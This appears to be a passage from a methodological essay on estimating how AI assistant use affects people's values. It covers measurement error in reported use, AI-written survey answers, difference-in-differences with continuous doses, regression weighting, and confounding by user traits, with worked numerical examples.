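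Entry requirements narrow the range of doses further. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2.6 million users of a different chatbot service, only 837 users met the same standard. Such requirements suit studies of long-term use, but they exclude the light users whom a study of doses needs for comparison. Collections of publicly posted conversations are no substitute because, as *ShareChat* (2025) cautions about its own collection, people probably share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

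A donated history also covers only one assistant. Of the 408 donors Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Someone who spends two hours a week with ChatGPT and eight with Claude would look like a light user. If light ChatGPT users tend to use other services heavily, their total dose could be similar to that of heavy ChatGPT users, and comparing the two groups would show little difference even if AI had a large effect.

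Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting histories from every service a person uses. That seems feasible, since 212 of the Indian participants in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* also donated their Google and YouTube histories. But personal histories don't cover indirect exposure, such as an email a colleague wrote with an AI assistant. They also leave out conversations the person deleted before downloading their history.

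### Random error in the dose

One might expect random mistakes in reported hours to cancel out in a large sample. They cancel out in the average, but they still flatten the gradient. Say that the true average change in a value score is

change = 1 + 0.4 × weekly hours

and that mean use is five hours. The average person's score then rises by three points. Assume that there is no confounding and that the line holds all the way down to zero hours, so that one of those points would have occurred without AI and AI caused the other two.

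Now suppose people's reports contain errors that average zero and have nothing to do with their real use or their values. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in reported hours that comes from real differences in use:

reliability = variance of true hours ÷ (variance of true hours + variance of errors)

Suppose the true slope is 0.4 and random errors double the variance of measured hours. The standard method of fitting a line divides the covariance of hours and change (a measure of how far they vary together) by the variance of hours. Random errors don't alter the covariance, so doubling the variance halves the estimated slope to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

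The error in the slope also makes the estimate at zero hours wrong. A fitted line always passes through the point for average hours and average change, which is still five hours and three points. With a slope of 0.2, the line reaches zero hours at 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 points. The researcher concludes that scores would have risen by two points without AI, when they would have risen by one, and that AI raised scores by one point on average, when it raised them by two.

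To see why this happens, let true hours and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours.

| Reported hours | Average true hours | Average change | Change if reports were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4 | 5 |

Many people who report ten hours of AI use have overestimated and use it for seven or eight, and many who report none have forgotten some use. The groups therefore differ less in actual use than in reported use, and their changes in values differ less than they would if the reports were accurate. This makes the estimated slope too shallow, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

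A reliability of 0.5 may be too high. If the logs were perfect and the errors in people's reports were random, a correlation of 0.38 between the two would mean the reports had a reliability of 0.38 squared, or about 0.14. If the logs contained as much random error as the reports, the reliability would be 0.38. In the example, the estimated average effect would then fall from two points to between 0.3 and 0.8.

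Adjusting for people's characteristics can make measurement error a bigger problem. If age and occupation explain half of the real variation in use, comparing people of the same age and occupation removes that half but leaves all of the error. A reliability of 0.5 would then fall to about 0.33. Researchers still need to control for confounding, so improving the measure of dose is better than using fewer controls.

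When some participants have both reports and logs, researchers can correct the slope by replacing each reported dose with the average logged dose of the people who gave that answer. In the table, "ten hours" becomes 7.5 and "none" becomes 2.5. The two groups then differ by two points over five hours, which gives the true slope of 0.4. This works if the logs are accurate on average and the people who share them misreport in the same ways as everyone else.

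Other reporting errors affect the estimates differently. If everyone reported twice their real hours, the slope per reported hour would halve, but the estimated change at zero hours and the average effect would both be correct. If everyone added three hours, the slope would be correct, but the estimated average effect would be too high, at 3.2 points instead of 2. Both kinds of report would correlate perfectly with the logs, so a high correlation doesn't show that self-reports will give an accurate estimate of AI's total effect.

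### Errors related to values

Random error in measuring exposure makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. Errors related to people's values can bias the estimate in either direction, or create an effect where there is none. In a hypothetical study, everyone uses an assistant for five hours a week and it influences no one. Half of the participants value independence highly and score 60 on a scale measuring it. They report only four hours because they are reluctant to admit that they rely on a machine. The other half score 40 and report six hours. The researcher would find that people who report two more hours of use score 20 points lower, although everyone's actual use is the same.

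*Generative AI in Higher Education* warns that students may underreport uses of AI that they consider academically inappropriate. In the learning experiment, students reported using AI for drafting and editing less often than the logs showed. Some may have forgotten, but their reports of other uses were similar to the logs. If the students who care most about honesty are also the most embarrassed about AI-written text, their reported dose will be too low for a reason connected with their values.

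Research on screen time shows that this kind of error can create an association. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the self-reported and tracked phone use of 495 adolescents. Their reports of use over the past year had a small association with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood (coefficient 0.05), but tracked use was not related to these symptoms. Unhappy teenagers may overestimate their phone use, although the two measures also covered different periods. Parry and colleagues cite another study in which the size of people's errors depended on their well-being.

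Measuring each person's change in values helps if the misreporting comes from a stable trait. In the example above, both groups' scores would stay the same, and the false gradient would disappear. Measuring change helps less if people's values and their reports change together. Someone who comes to value independence more during the study may both score higher and start to play down their AI use, so a study that asks about use only at the end would find that people who reported light use had moved toward independence. Logs are better protection than self-reports, provided that willingness to share them is unrelated to the values under study.

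### Survey answers written by AI

Heavy users may also have an assistant fill in the survey. Their recorded values will then partly be the assistant's, and this will happen more often the more a person uses AI. A researcher would see heavy users' answers lean toward the assistant's positions, the same pattern that real influence on their values would produce.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how common this is by matching the times of donors' ChatGPT conversations to the times at which they were completing studies on Prolific. Of 712,930 submissions, 1% involved answers that ChatGPT had supplied or substantially helped with. Of those, 55.1% included help with a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or preference. An increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use went with about twice the odds of such help. (These figures leave out help from other assistants, and donors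 may not have submitted everything that ChatGPT suggested.)

At that rate the bias is small. Suppose people's own answers average 50 and the assistant's answer is 70. If AI answers for 0.5% of light users and 2% of heavy users, their averages will be 50.1 and 50.4, a false difference of 0.3 points. If AI answered for 10% of heavy users instead of 2%, the difference would be 1.9 points, large enough to be mistaken for value drift.

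The rate could well be higher on some platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants whether they had used AI to help fill out the survey. Nobody on Prolific said yes, but 38.8% did on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some of these people may have been clicking at random, which is also a reason to distrust their answers.

Self-reports are not a reliable check on AI use. In the survey that accompanied Sehgal and colleagues' analysis, 11% of Prolific participants said they had ever used AI on a study. The donors' histories showed that 68% of them had, though all the donors were weekly ChatGPT users. About 63% of the survey's participants used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the donors, the true figure for the survey would be at least 43%.

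Removing the donors with the most affected submissions would help, because 5% of donors accounted for 64% of those submissions. But these donors would tend to be heavy users, so removing them would leave fewer people at the top of the dose range. Software for detecting AI text is also poorly suited to value questionnaires, which mostly ask people to choose a point on a scale. Prolific's detector, for example, checks only open-ended questions. A safer approach is to interview a random part of the sample in person, where nobody can consult an AI assistant, and check whether heavy and light users differ as much as they do online.

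## What a difference between heavy and light users estimates

Heavy and light users may have held different values before either group tried an AI assistant. A single survey can't separate those differences from AI's effect, even if it measures AI use perfectly. If researchers surveyed the same people before and after assistants spread, they can compare how much each group's values changed. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* because it takes the difference between the two groups' changes.

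Suppose researchers measured how much people valued independence in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and surveyed the same people again in 2026. By then, the light users spend two hours a week with an assistant and the heavy users spend ten.

| | Light users (2 hours) | Heavy users (10 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in 2022 | 50 | 44 |
| Average score in 2026 | 53 | 55 |
| Change | +3 | +11 |

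The heavy users' average started six points below the light users' average and is two points above it in 2026, so it rose by eight points more. Dividing that by the eight-hour difference in weekly use gives a gradient of 1.0 point per weekly hour.

*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) explains when comparing people with different amounts of exposure justifies a conclusion such as "an extra hour a week raises a person's score by one point". The textbook version of difference-in-differences compares a treated group with an untreated one, but economists also use the method for treatments that reach everyone. The paper's first draft gives the example of Card's 1992 study of a rise in the US federal minimum wage. The rise applied in every state, so Card compared states where many teenagers earned less than the new minimum with states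 where few did.

### The effect of one dose on people who chose another

The level effect is the effect of a given amount of exposure compared with none, and the slope effect is the effect of a small increase in exposure, here per extra hour. The two are the same for a yes-or-no treatment because it has only one step, from untreated to treated. With hours of use they can differ, and both can vary from person to person.

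Callaway and colleagues therefore use a notation that keeps track of both the dose and the people. ATT(a|b) is the average effect of dose a, compared with no exposure, on people who actually received dose b:

ATT(a|b) = average of Y(a) − Y(0) among people whose dose is b

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". In the example, ATT(10|10) is the effect of ten hours of use a week on the heavy users, and ATT(2|10) is the effect two hours a week would have had on the same people. No survey can measure ATT(2|10) directly, because these people used an assistant for ten hours a week, not two.

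Let Δ(d) be the average change in score among people at dose d. Nobody had used ChatGPT in early 2022, so everyone's first score is a score without exposure. Adding and subtracting the score that the same people would have had in 2026 without AI splits their change into two parts:

Δ(d) = average of [Y₂₀₂₆(d) − Y₂₀₂₆(0)] + average of [Y₂₀₂₆(0) − Y₂₀₂₂(0)]

Both averages are over the people at dose d. The first is ATT(d|d), the effect of the dose they chose. The second is how much they would have changed anyway. *Parallel trends* is the assumption that this second part is the same number at every dose. If we call that number τ, then

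Δ(d) = τ + ATT(d|d)

If some people had no exposure, their average change would be τ, and subtracting it would leave ATT(d|d). When everyone has some exposure, researchers can only subtract the change at a low dose l from the change at a high dose h:

Δ(h) − Δ(l) = ATT(h|h) − ATT(l|l)

Callaway and colleagues prove this result for a fully exposed population in their *Supplementary Appendix* (2025). The result depends on parallel trends. If the heavy users' scores would have risen by four points without AI and the light users' by two, perhaps because of their ages or jobs, then AI would not have caused two of the eight points in the example.

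The derivation also depends on a first survey taken before exposure. In a panel that began in 2025, most people's first scores would already include some effect of AI. If any use of an assistant adds four points within a few weeks, the panel data would show none of that rise for people who started using one in 2024.

### Selection on responsiveness

With parallel trends, the eight-point gap in the example is ATT(10|10) − ATT(2|2). This is a difference between two effects of AI, but it is not the effect of eight extra hours on anyone, because the two effects belong to different people. To find the part that comes from the extra hours, add and subtract ATT(l|h), the effect that the low dose would have had on heavy users:

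ATT(h|h) − ATT(l|l) = [ATT(h|h) − ATT(l|h)] + [ATT(l|h) − ATT(l|l)]

The first bracket is the effect of moving heavy users from the low dose to the high one. The second is the difference between how heavy and light users respond to the same low dose. Callaway and colleagues call this difference selection bias, but *selection on responsiveness* is more specific, since it arises when people who choose different doses would also respond differently to the same dose.

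Suppose we could see what lies behind the survey results:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Change without AI | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of AI at the dose they chose | 1 | 9 |
| Effect AI would have had at 2 hours | 1 | 3 |

The heavy users' extra eight hours raised their scores by six points, from three to nine points above the no-AI level, or 0.75 points per hour. The observed gradient of 1.0 is a third too high because the heavy users would have moved two points more than the light users even at the same two hours. If the heavy users cut back to two hours and the effect of the extra use disappeared, their average would fall by six points, not the eight that the observed gradient implies.

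The comparison may be even less accurate for light users. The effect of raising their use to ten hours depends on ATT(10|2), which nobody has observed either. If ATT(10|2) were four points, the extra eight hours would add three points, or about 0.38 per hour.

Responsiveness to an assistant could rise or fall with use. People who find its advice persuasive have a reason to ask for more of it, but people who notice it changing their minds may decide to use it less. The direction matters because, if heavier users would respond more strongly to every dose, the observed gradient is an upper limit on the slope effect for the people at each dose.

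Measuring the dose in total hours of use can create differences in responsiveness too. If the programmer described earlier cut back to the advice-seeker's one hour a week, they would probably still spend that hour coding, with little effect on their values. Counting only hours of conversation about values would remove this difference, though people could still differ in how easily such conversations influence them.

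The same split applies to small differences in dose. If the average change rises smoothly with hours of use, its slope at dose d is:

slope of Δ at d = slope effect at d for people at d + rate at which ATT(d|b) rises with b, at b = d

The last term compares the effect of the same dose on different people. At five hours, for example, it is the difference in the effect of five hours of use between people who use an assistant for five hours and people who use it slightly more.

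In an extreme case, the whole gradient comes from this term. In their first draft, Callaway and colleagues describe people who know how a treatment affects them and choose the dose that benefits them most. Suppose people talk to a companion chatbot until more conversation would no longer make them feel more connected. One person stops at two hours, having gained one point on a scale of social connection, and another stops at ten, having gained nine. A little more use would not raise either person's score, so both slope effects are zero, but comparing the two people still gives a gradient of 1.0 point per hour. People seem more likely to choose their amount of use this way when the outcome is something they want from a chatbot, such as company, than when it is a value score they have never thought about.

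A dose-response pattern does not rule out selection on responsiveness. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer of research on smoking and cancer, included a dose-response gradient among his criteria for inferring causes. He argued that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with each additional daily cigarette greatly strengthened the simpler evidence that smokers died of it more often than nonsmokers. For AI use, a perfectly straight gradient of 1.0 point per hour could be the sum of two straight lines, with 0.75 points coming from the use itself and 0.25 from heavier users being more responsive.

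### A flat gradient when everyone has changed

Suppose AI raises the scores of both light and heavy users by four points, and other causes add two more. Both groups' averages rise by six points, so the gradient is zero, although AI caused two-thirds of the change.

Further hours may add nothing, as in history B earlier, in which case the slope effect is zero. Or the heavy users may be harder to influence and would have moved only one point at two hours. In that case their extra eight hours added three points, but the gradient is flat because the more responsive light users moved just as far in two hours. A flat gradient therefore doesn't show that additional use has no effect.

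Economists have found the same problem in studies of spending. Callaway and colleagues cite Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, who compared American regions to estimate how much people spend out of stock market gains. Wealthy regions gain more when share prices rise, but people there may spend a smaller part of each extra dollar. The stock market could then raise spending equally in every region, and a comparison of regions would show no effect.

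### Strong parallel trends

To interpret the gradient as the effect of additional use, researchers need an assumption about how people respond to AI as well as about how they would have changed without it. Callaway and colleagues call it *strong parallel trends*. For every dose d,

average change if all users had dose d = average change among people who actually had dose d

In other words, the people at each dose show how users in general would have changed at that dose. When everyone is a user, the left side is an average over the whole population, so subtracting the equation for a low dose from the equation for a high one gives

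Δ(h) − Δ(l) = m(h) − m(l)

Under strong parallel trends, the observed difference between heavy and light users is a real difference between two points on the dose-response curve, because the assumption rules out selection on responsiveness. But m(0), the curve's value at zero exposure, is still unknown, so even this assumption gives only the curve's shape among users, not its height above m(0).

The formal definition does not strictly include ordinary parallel trends. If researchers assume both, the effect of each dose on the people who chose it equals its average effect on all users. This is not true in the first example. The light users' scores rose by three points at two hours a week, but the heavy users' scores would have risen by five at that dose, so the light users' rise is smaller than the average for all users.

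Callaway and colleagues consider this assumption implausible in many settings and do not recommend that researchers readily adopt it. They also observe that economists commonly state the ordinary parallel trends assumption but interpret their results as if they had assumed the strong version. A study of AI use would make this mistake if it showed that heavy and light users had similar trends before 2022 and then reported the gradient as the effect of an extra hour.

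Checking earlier trends is the standard test of parallel trends. If surveys from 2018, 2020 and 2022 show that the future heavy and light users were changing at the same rate, it is more likely that they would have continued to do so without AI. But nobody was using ChatGPT in those years, so the surveys cannot show how anyone responds to it. In the first example, the two groups could have followed identical paths for decades before 2022, and the gradient would still be a third too high.

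A study of American hospitals shows that earlier trends can give little reassurance about responsiveness. In 1983 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs but kept subsidising their capital costs, such as buildings and equipment. Acemoglu and Finkelstein used the share of each hospital's patient days that Medicare covered as the dose. They expected hospitals with larger Medicare shares to shift more from labour to capital. Hospitals with different shares had fairly similar trends before the reform and diverged sharply afterwards. Callaway and colleagues remark that researchers would usually take this as strong causal evidence.

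Callaway and colleagues estimated the slope at each dose and found that it was large for small Medicare shares but slightly negative for most others. In economic theory, losing more of a labour subsidy should not make a hospital use less capital relative to labour, so they conclude that strong parallel trends, the theory, or both may be wrong. Trends before the reform could not show which, because no hospital had yet responded to it.

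Researchers can weaken the assumption if they accept a narrower conclusion. They might assume only that people who use an assistant for eight to twelve hours a week respond alike. Comparisons within that range would estimate the effect of additional use on those heavy users. Or they could assume that responses are alike only among people of the same age and occupation who use AI for the same purposes. This second version seems especially useful for AI, since purpose is an obvious reason for responses to differ. But it requires enough people with different levels of use within each group.

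The claims that a heavy–light comparison can support depend on what researchers are willing to assume:

| Claim | Assumption needed |
|---|---|
| Heavy users' scores rose more than light users' scores | None about trends or responsiveness |
| AI raised heavy users' scores more than light users' scores, at the doses they chose | Parallel trends |
| Moving all users from the low dose to the high one would raise their average score by this amount | Strong parallel trends |
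| AI raised heavy users' scores by this amount compared with no exposure | Parallel trends, plus an unexposed group or an assumption in its place |

### The usual regression

Real samples contain many doses, so researchers usually summarise the comparison with a single regression:

score = person effect + period effect + β × dose × after

Here "after" is 1 in the second survey and 0 in the first. The person effect absorbs stable differences between people, such as the heavy users' lower starting scores, and the period effect absorbs changes that everyone shares. Economists call this a *two-way fixed-effects regression*. With two surveys, β is the slope of the straight line that best fits people's changes in score plotted against their doses.

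To see what β measures, let p(d) be the share of people at dose d, let d̄ be the mean dose, and let V be the variance of the dose. If parallel trends holds,

β = sum over all doses of w(d) × ATT(d|d) ÷ d, where w(d) = p(d) × d(d − d̄) ÷ V

ATT(d|d) ÷ d is the effect of AI per hour of use at dose d. The weights w(d) add up to one, as in an ordinary average, but they are negative for people whose dose is below the mean, because d − d̄ is negative for them.

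Suppose a third of people use an assistant for two hours a week, a third for six and a third for ten:

| Dose | Effect of AI | Effect per hour | Weight | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 6 hours | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 9 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.125 |

The contributions add up to 1.0. If AI had raised the two-hour users' scores by three points instead of one, β would fall to 0.75, so a larger effect of AI would produce a smaller coefficient. The coefficient can even have the opposite sign from AI's overall effect. If AI raised scores by four points at two hours and by two points at ten, β would be −0.25.

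The negative weights arise because the regression uses people with below-average doses as a comparison group. When everyone in the sample uses AI, any effect AI had on those people is counted as background change and subtracted. Unexposed people would also have negative weights, but AI would have had no effect on them to subtract. If more than two-thirds of the sample in this example were unexposed, the mean dose would fall below two hours and every user's weight would be positive. That can't happen when everyone has some exposure, because some users must be below the mean unless all the doses are equal.

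Economists have found a related problem in regressions that compare early and late adopters of a yes-or-no treatment. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that these regressions are most likely to give negative weights to the earliest adopters.

The weights do not matter if the effect per hour does not depend on the dose people choose. If AI added 0.9 points per hour at every dose in the table, β would be 0.9. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (2025) gives this condition, and a test of it, for populations in which everyone has a positive dose. The condition is strong because it rules out both selection on responsiveness and an initial effect that is the same at any dose.

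Researchers who want only the slope effect have less reason to worry about negative weights. Callaway and colleagues show that β is also a weighted average of the slopes of Δ(d), with weights that are all positive. Under strong parallel trends, those slopes are slope effects, so if they are all positive, β must be positive too. Under only ordinary parallel trends, the slopes also include selection on responsiveness.

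Even then, β may describe few of the people in the study. The regression gives the most weight to the slope at the mean dose and less to slopes farther from it, regardless of where most people are. AI use is so skewed that the mean can be far from typical. Among the children in the parental-monitoring study who used AI apps, mean use was about 13 times the median, so a regression on their minutes of use would give the most weight to the slope at a dose that few of them reached.

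The weights also change with the sample. About 15% of the hospitals in the Medicare study were unexposed to the reform. When Callaway and colleagues removed them, β fell by 78%, although the slopes among the remaining hospitals did not change. Similarly, a survey that includes people with no apparent AI exposure could produce a very different coefficient from one that excludes them, even if AI affects users identically in both.

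A better approach is to estimate the average change separately at each dose, or within narrow ranges of hours, and plot the results. Researchers can then calculate the slopes between neighbouring doses and average them, weighting them by the number of people at each dose. In the hospital data, this average did not change when Callaway and colleagues removed the unexposed hospitals.

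## User traits that affect both AI use and values

Comparing changes in people's values removes stable differences between heavy and light users, but not the influence of traits that affect how much those values change. If such a trait also leads people to use AI more, the values of heavy and light users would have diverged even without AI, which violates the parallel trends assumption.

### Who uses AI more

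AI use rises quite sharply with education and income. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI*, reports US Census figures showing that 75% of adults with a bachelor's degree had used AI, compared with 33% of those without a high school diploma. In a poll of American and British workers that Bailey cites, more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners.

AI use also varies with age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally, so a better opinion of AI doesn't explain their higher use.

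Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of traits in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*. They surveyed a panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year. Men, younger adults, graduates, people with higher incomes and people in analytical occupations were more likely to use language models. So were Democratic-leaning people and those with above-median cognitive ability, internet literacy or openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty).

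Angrisani and colleagues found no sign that these gaps were closing, and many seemed to be widening. But the research organisation NORC ran two surveys four months apart and found that less educated groups had the biggest gains in use. The findings may differ because of the studies' timing or questions. If the mix of heavy users is changing, the amount of confounding will change too, so a correction that worked in one year may not work in another.

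Politics is an obvious worry in a study of values. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed 34,749 survey responses from 17,369 American workers in 2024 and 2025. They counted people as frequent users if they used AI at work daily or a few times a week. In the last quarter of 2025 this included 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans. They then calculated Democrats' lead over the whole period with different controls:

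| Controls, besides the date of the survey | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Education | 0.8 points |
| All of the above | −2.1 points |

Controlling for education alone removes most of the gap, and the remaining 0.8 points are not statistically significant. With every control included, Democrats are slightly less likely than Republicans to be frequent users. Party therefore seems to predict use at work mainly because Democrats and Republicans differ in schooling and jobs. Angrisani and colleagues associate political orientation with the gaps they found, but they did not restrict their question to work, so politics may matter more for AI use outside work.

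Democrats and Republicans also use AI differently. Among workers who used it, Democrats were more likely to generate ideas with it (49.7% vs. 41.7%), while Republicans were more likely to use it with customers (22.1% vs. 14.5%).

Emily McKinley and colleagues also measured personality in their study of browsing histories. Students who visited AI sites more often scored slightly higher on narcissism and psychopathy, as Dolan recounts. "Prolific users", for whom AI sites made up more than 4% of website visits, scored much higher on both traits and on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people. The researchers found fewer such associations in the general public, including a modest one with Machiavellianism. Machiavellianism is close to being a value itself, so a single survey of students might find that heavy users care less about honesty even if AI did not cause the difference.

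### Which traits also predict changes in values

None of these studies tracked people's values, so they don't show whether the same traits predict how those values would have changed without AI.

The evidence is best for education, although it concerns political opinions. *Americans' ideological differences have decreased by race, increased by education* uses large surveys from presidential election years between 2008 and 2024 to place people on a liberal–conservative scale according to their views on specific issues. The average positions of education groups moved further apart, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. If the trend continued, a study that started in 2022 would find the political views of heavy users, who are more often graduates, moving away from those of light users. (These are averages for groups and not for the same people over time, so changes in who goes to college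 could explain some of the trend.)

Age probably matters as well. In 1989, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin used American election surveys that had interviewed the same people repeatedly, and found that political attitudes were most changeable in late adolescence and early adulthood. Young people's individual changes could cancel out, leaving their average score the same. But if the whole country is drifting in one direction, young people may drift further than older people.

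Party affiliation is harder to interpret because people whose values change may switch party. We don't know whether openness and the three darker traits affect values. People who are open to experience seem likely to revise their values more often, but the studies of AI use did not test this.

### A gradient without any effect

A hypothetical trait called restlessness makes people try new tools and value independence more over time. In this example, restless people's scores rise by three points between 2022 and 2026, other people's scores do not change, and AI affects nobody.

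| Weekly use | Share who are restless | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 0.6 |
| 5 hours | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10 hours | 80% | 2.4 |

If each dose has the same number of people, a straight line fitted to these averages rises by about 0.2 points per hour, from about 0.4 points at zero hours. The average user changed by 1.5 points, and AI caused none of that change, but a researcher who trusted the line would attribute about 1.1 points to AI.

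Bradford Hill, who counted a gradient as evidence of causation, answered this kind of objection in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965). He argued that any other explanation for smokers' lung cancer would have to be closely linked both with smoking and with the amount people smoked, so researchers should easily detect it. Restlessness is linked with the amount of AI use in the same way, but whether researchers would notice it depends on how strong the link has to be to explain the gradient.

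A hidden trait would need an extremely strong link to smoking to explain why smokers die of lung cancer more often. Hill gives annual lung cancer death rates among British doctors of 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 for those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, a ratio of 32. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published a way to judge such ratios, which Rosenbaum (2016), in *The cross-cut statistic and its sensitivity to bias in observational studies*, calls the oldest and most familiar form of sensitivity analysis. By their argument, if smoking has no effect, a hidden trait can produce a 32-fold difference only if it is at least 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers. Even if all the heaviest smokers had the trait, at most about 3% of non-smokers could have it.

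A much smaller difference between the groups could explain the AI example. The ten-hour users changed four times as much as the one-hour users, and restlessness is four times as common among them. Hill conceded that weaker associations are easier to explain away. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and he thought it much easier in that case to name other features of life, such as diet or lack of exercise, that might be the real cause. Any effect of AI on values is likely to resemble the thrombosis case more than the lung cancer case, so a gradient would be only weak evidence of causation.

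In his 2003 paper *Does a dose–response relationship reduce sensitivity to hidden bias?*, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum concluded that it may or may not, and that researchers can find out by analysing their own data. In his framework, researchers pair people who are alike on every measured trait but have different doses. They then ask how far an unmeasured trait could have influenced which person got the higher dose. Γ (gamma) is the size of this hidden bias. When Γ is 1, either person was equally likely to get the higher dose, and when Γ is 4, the odds can be as high as four to one that the heavier user would have changed more anyway.

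If a five-hour user and a one-hour user from the example are paired at random, only the heavier user is restless in 40% of pairs (50% × 80%), and only the lighter user is restless in 10% (50% × 20%). So when the two people's scores change by different amounts, the heavier user's score changes more four times out of five. A hidden bias of Γ = 4 would be needed to explain this. For pairs of a ten-hour user and a one-hour user, the figures are 64% and 4%, and the bias would have to be Γ = 16.

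Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, proposed a measure of how much features such as a dose-response relationship help to distinguish real effects from hidden bias. The measure is the amount of hidden bias that a study's result could withstand if the sample were extremely large. Here it is 4 for the smaller difference in dose and 16 for the larger one. The true bias in these comparisons is also 4 and 16, because restlessness becomes more common as use increases, so comparing the extremes only appears to give much stronger evidence. The calculation shows how much bias it would take to explain the result, but researchers need other evidence to judge whether that much bias exists.

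A gradient is more helpful when the likely confounders stop increasing at some dose. If half of both the five-hour and ten-hour users were restless, the trait would produce changes of 0.6, 1.5 and 1.5 points, so it could not explain a further rise to 2.4 points at ten hours. Researchers might have reason to expect equal shares of restless users if, for example, people used AI for ten hours instead of five mainly because their employer had paid for it.

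### Adjusting for measured traits

If researchers have measured restlessness, they can adjust for it. With one trait they could simply compare restless people with each other, but with thirty traits there would be almost nobody left in each group. The *generalized propensity score* combines the traits into a single number:

r(d, x) = probability of having dose d among people with traits x

When the dose is continuous, r is a probability density. Keisuke Hirano and Guido Imbens developed this version in 2004.

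Researchers first fit a model that predicts people's doses from their traits. They then use it to calculate how likely each person was to have the dose they actually had. One way to use the score is to give each person a weight equal to the overall share of people at their dose divided by their own score. People whose dose is unusual for someone like them therefore count for more. With 300 users, 100 at each dose, the calculation is:

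| | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless people | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Their score, r | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Their weight | 2.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Other people | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Their score, r | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Their weight | 0.625 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weighted average change | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After weighting, half of the people at every dose are restless, and the false gradient disappears. If the measured traits also account for differences in how strongly people respond to AI, the same weighting removes selection on responsiveness.

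Weighting relies on researchers having measured every important trait that affects both use and values. The study must also include people of every kind at every level of use. The 20 restless one-hour users count as 50 people in the calculation, so a few unusual answers among them could change the result. If the study had no such users, weighting could not make up for their absence. This is a problem for studies of AI because very heavy users are rare, and some kinds of people may not appear among them.

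Adjusting for a poorly measured trait can leave most of its bias in place. If a questionnaire misclassified one in five restless people and one in five others, adjusting for its results would reduce the false difference between ten-hour and one-hour users only from 1.8 points to 1.3, leaving nearly three-quarters of it. Short personality questionnaires could easily contain that much error, so openness could still explain much of a study's result even if the study controlled for it.

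### Traits that AI use can change

Researchers shouldn't adjust for every difference between heavy and light users, because AI may have caused some of them. For example, long conversations with a chatbot might leave people less time for friends, which might make them value independence more. Comparing only people who now see their friends equally often would hide this effect.

Adjusting for a consequence of AI use can also create a false gradient. Suppose AI has no effect on values, and ambitious people's scores rise by three points whether or not they use it, while other people's scores stay the same. Half of the heavy users and half of the light users are ambitious, so both groups' scores rise by 1.5 points on average. Now suppose people get promoted if they are heavy users, ambitious, or both. All the heavy users get promoted, but only the ambitious light users do. Among promoted people,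 light users' scores therefore rise by three points and heavy users' by an average of 1.5. A researcher who compared people at the same job level would think that heavy AI use had made scores rise less.

AI use could itself change a person's occupation, income, party or attitudes to AI, so adjusting for these traits risks removing part of the effect under study. McKinley's team found that people who used AI more also viewed it more favourably, but using it may have produced the favourable view. The safest course is to adjust for traits as they were before people began using AI, such as their occupation in early 2022. These older records miss later changes unrelated to AI, which may leave some confounding, but that is usually a smaller problem than removing part of the effect.

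### Comparing people with their earlier selves

A survey that follows the same people over time uses each person as their own control. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, including unmeasured ones, but not the influence of restlessness, which can lead someone both to use AI more and to change their values.

With another survey from before assistants existed, researchers can subtract each person's earlier change from their later one. If restless people's scores also rose by three points between 2018 and 2022, their change did not speed up when AI arrived, and the subtraction gives the correct result of zero at every dose.

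The subtraction is correct only if people would have kept changing at their earlier rate without AI. If restless people's values began to change in 2022 for another reason, such as the spread of remote work, their earlier change was zero and subtracting it removes nothing. The method also increases random error. If errors are independent and equally large in each survey, they add three times as much variance to each person's result with three surveys as with two.

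Researchers can instead use the earlier survey as a check. In the example, the future ten-hour users would already have changed by 2.4 points between 2018 and 2022, and the future one-hour users by 0.6. AI assistants could not have caused that difference, so the same difference after 2022 should not count as evidence that AI changed users' values.

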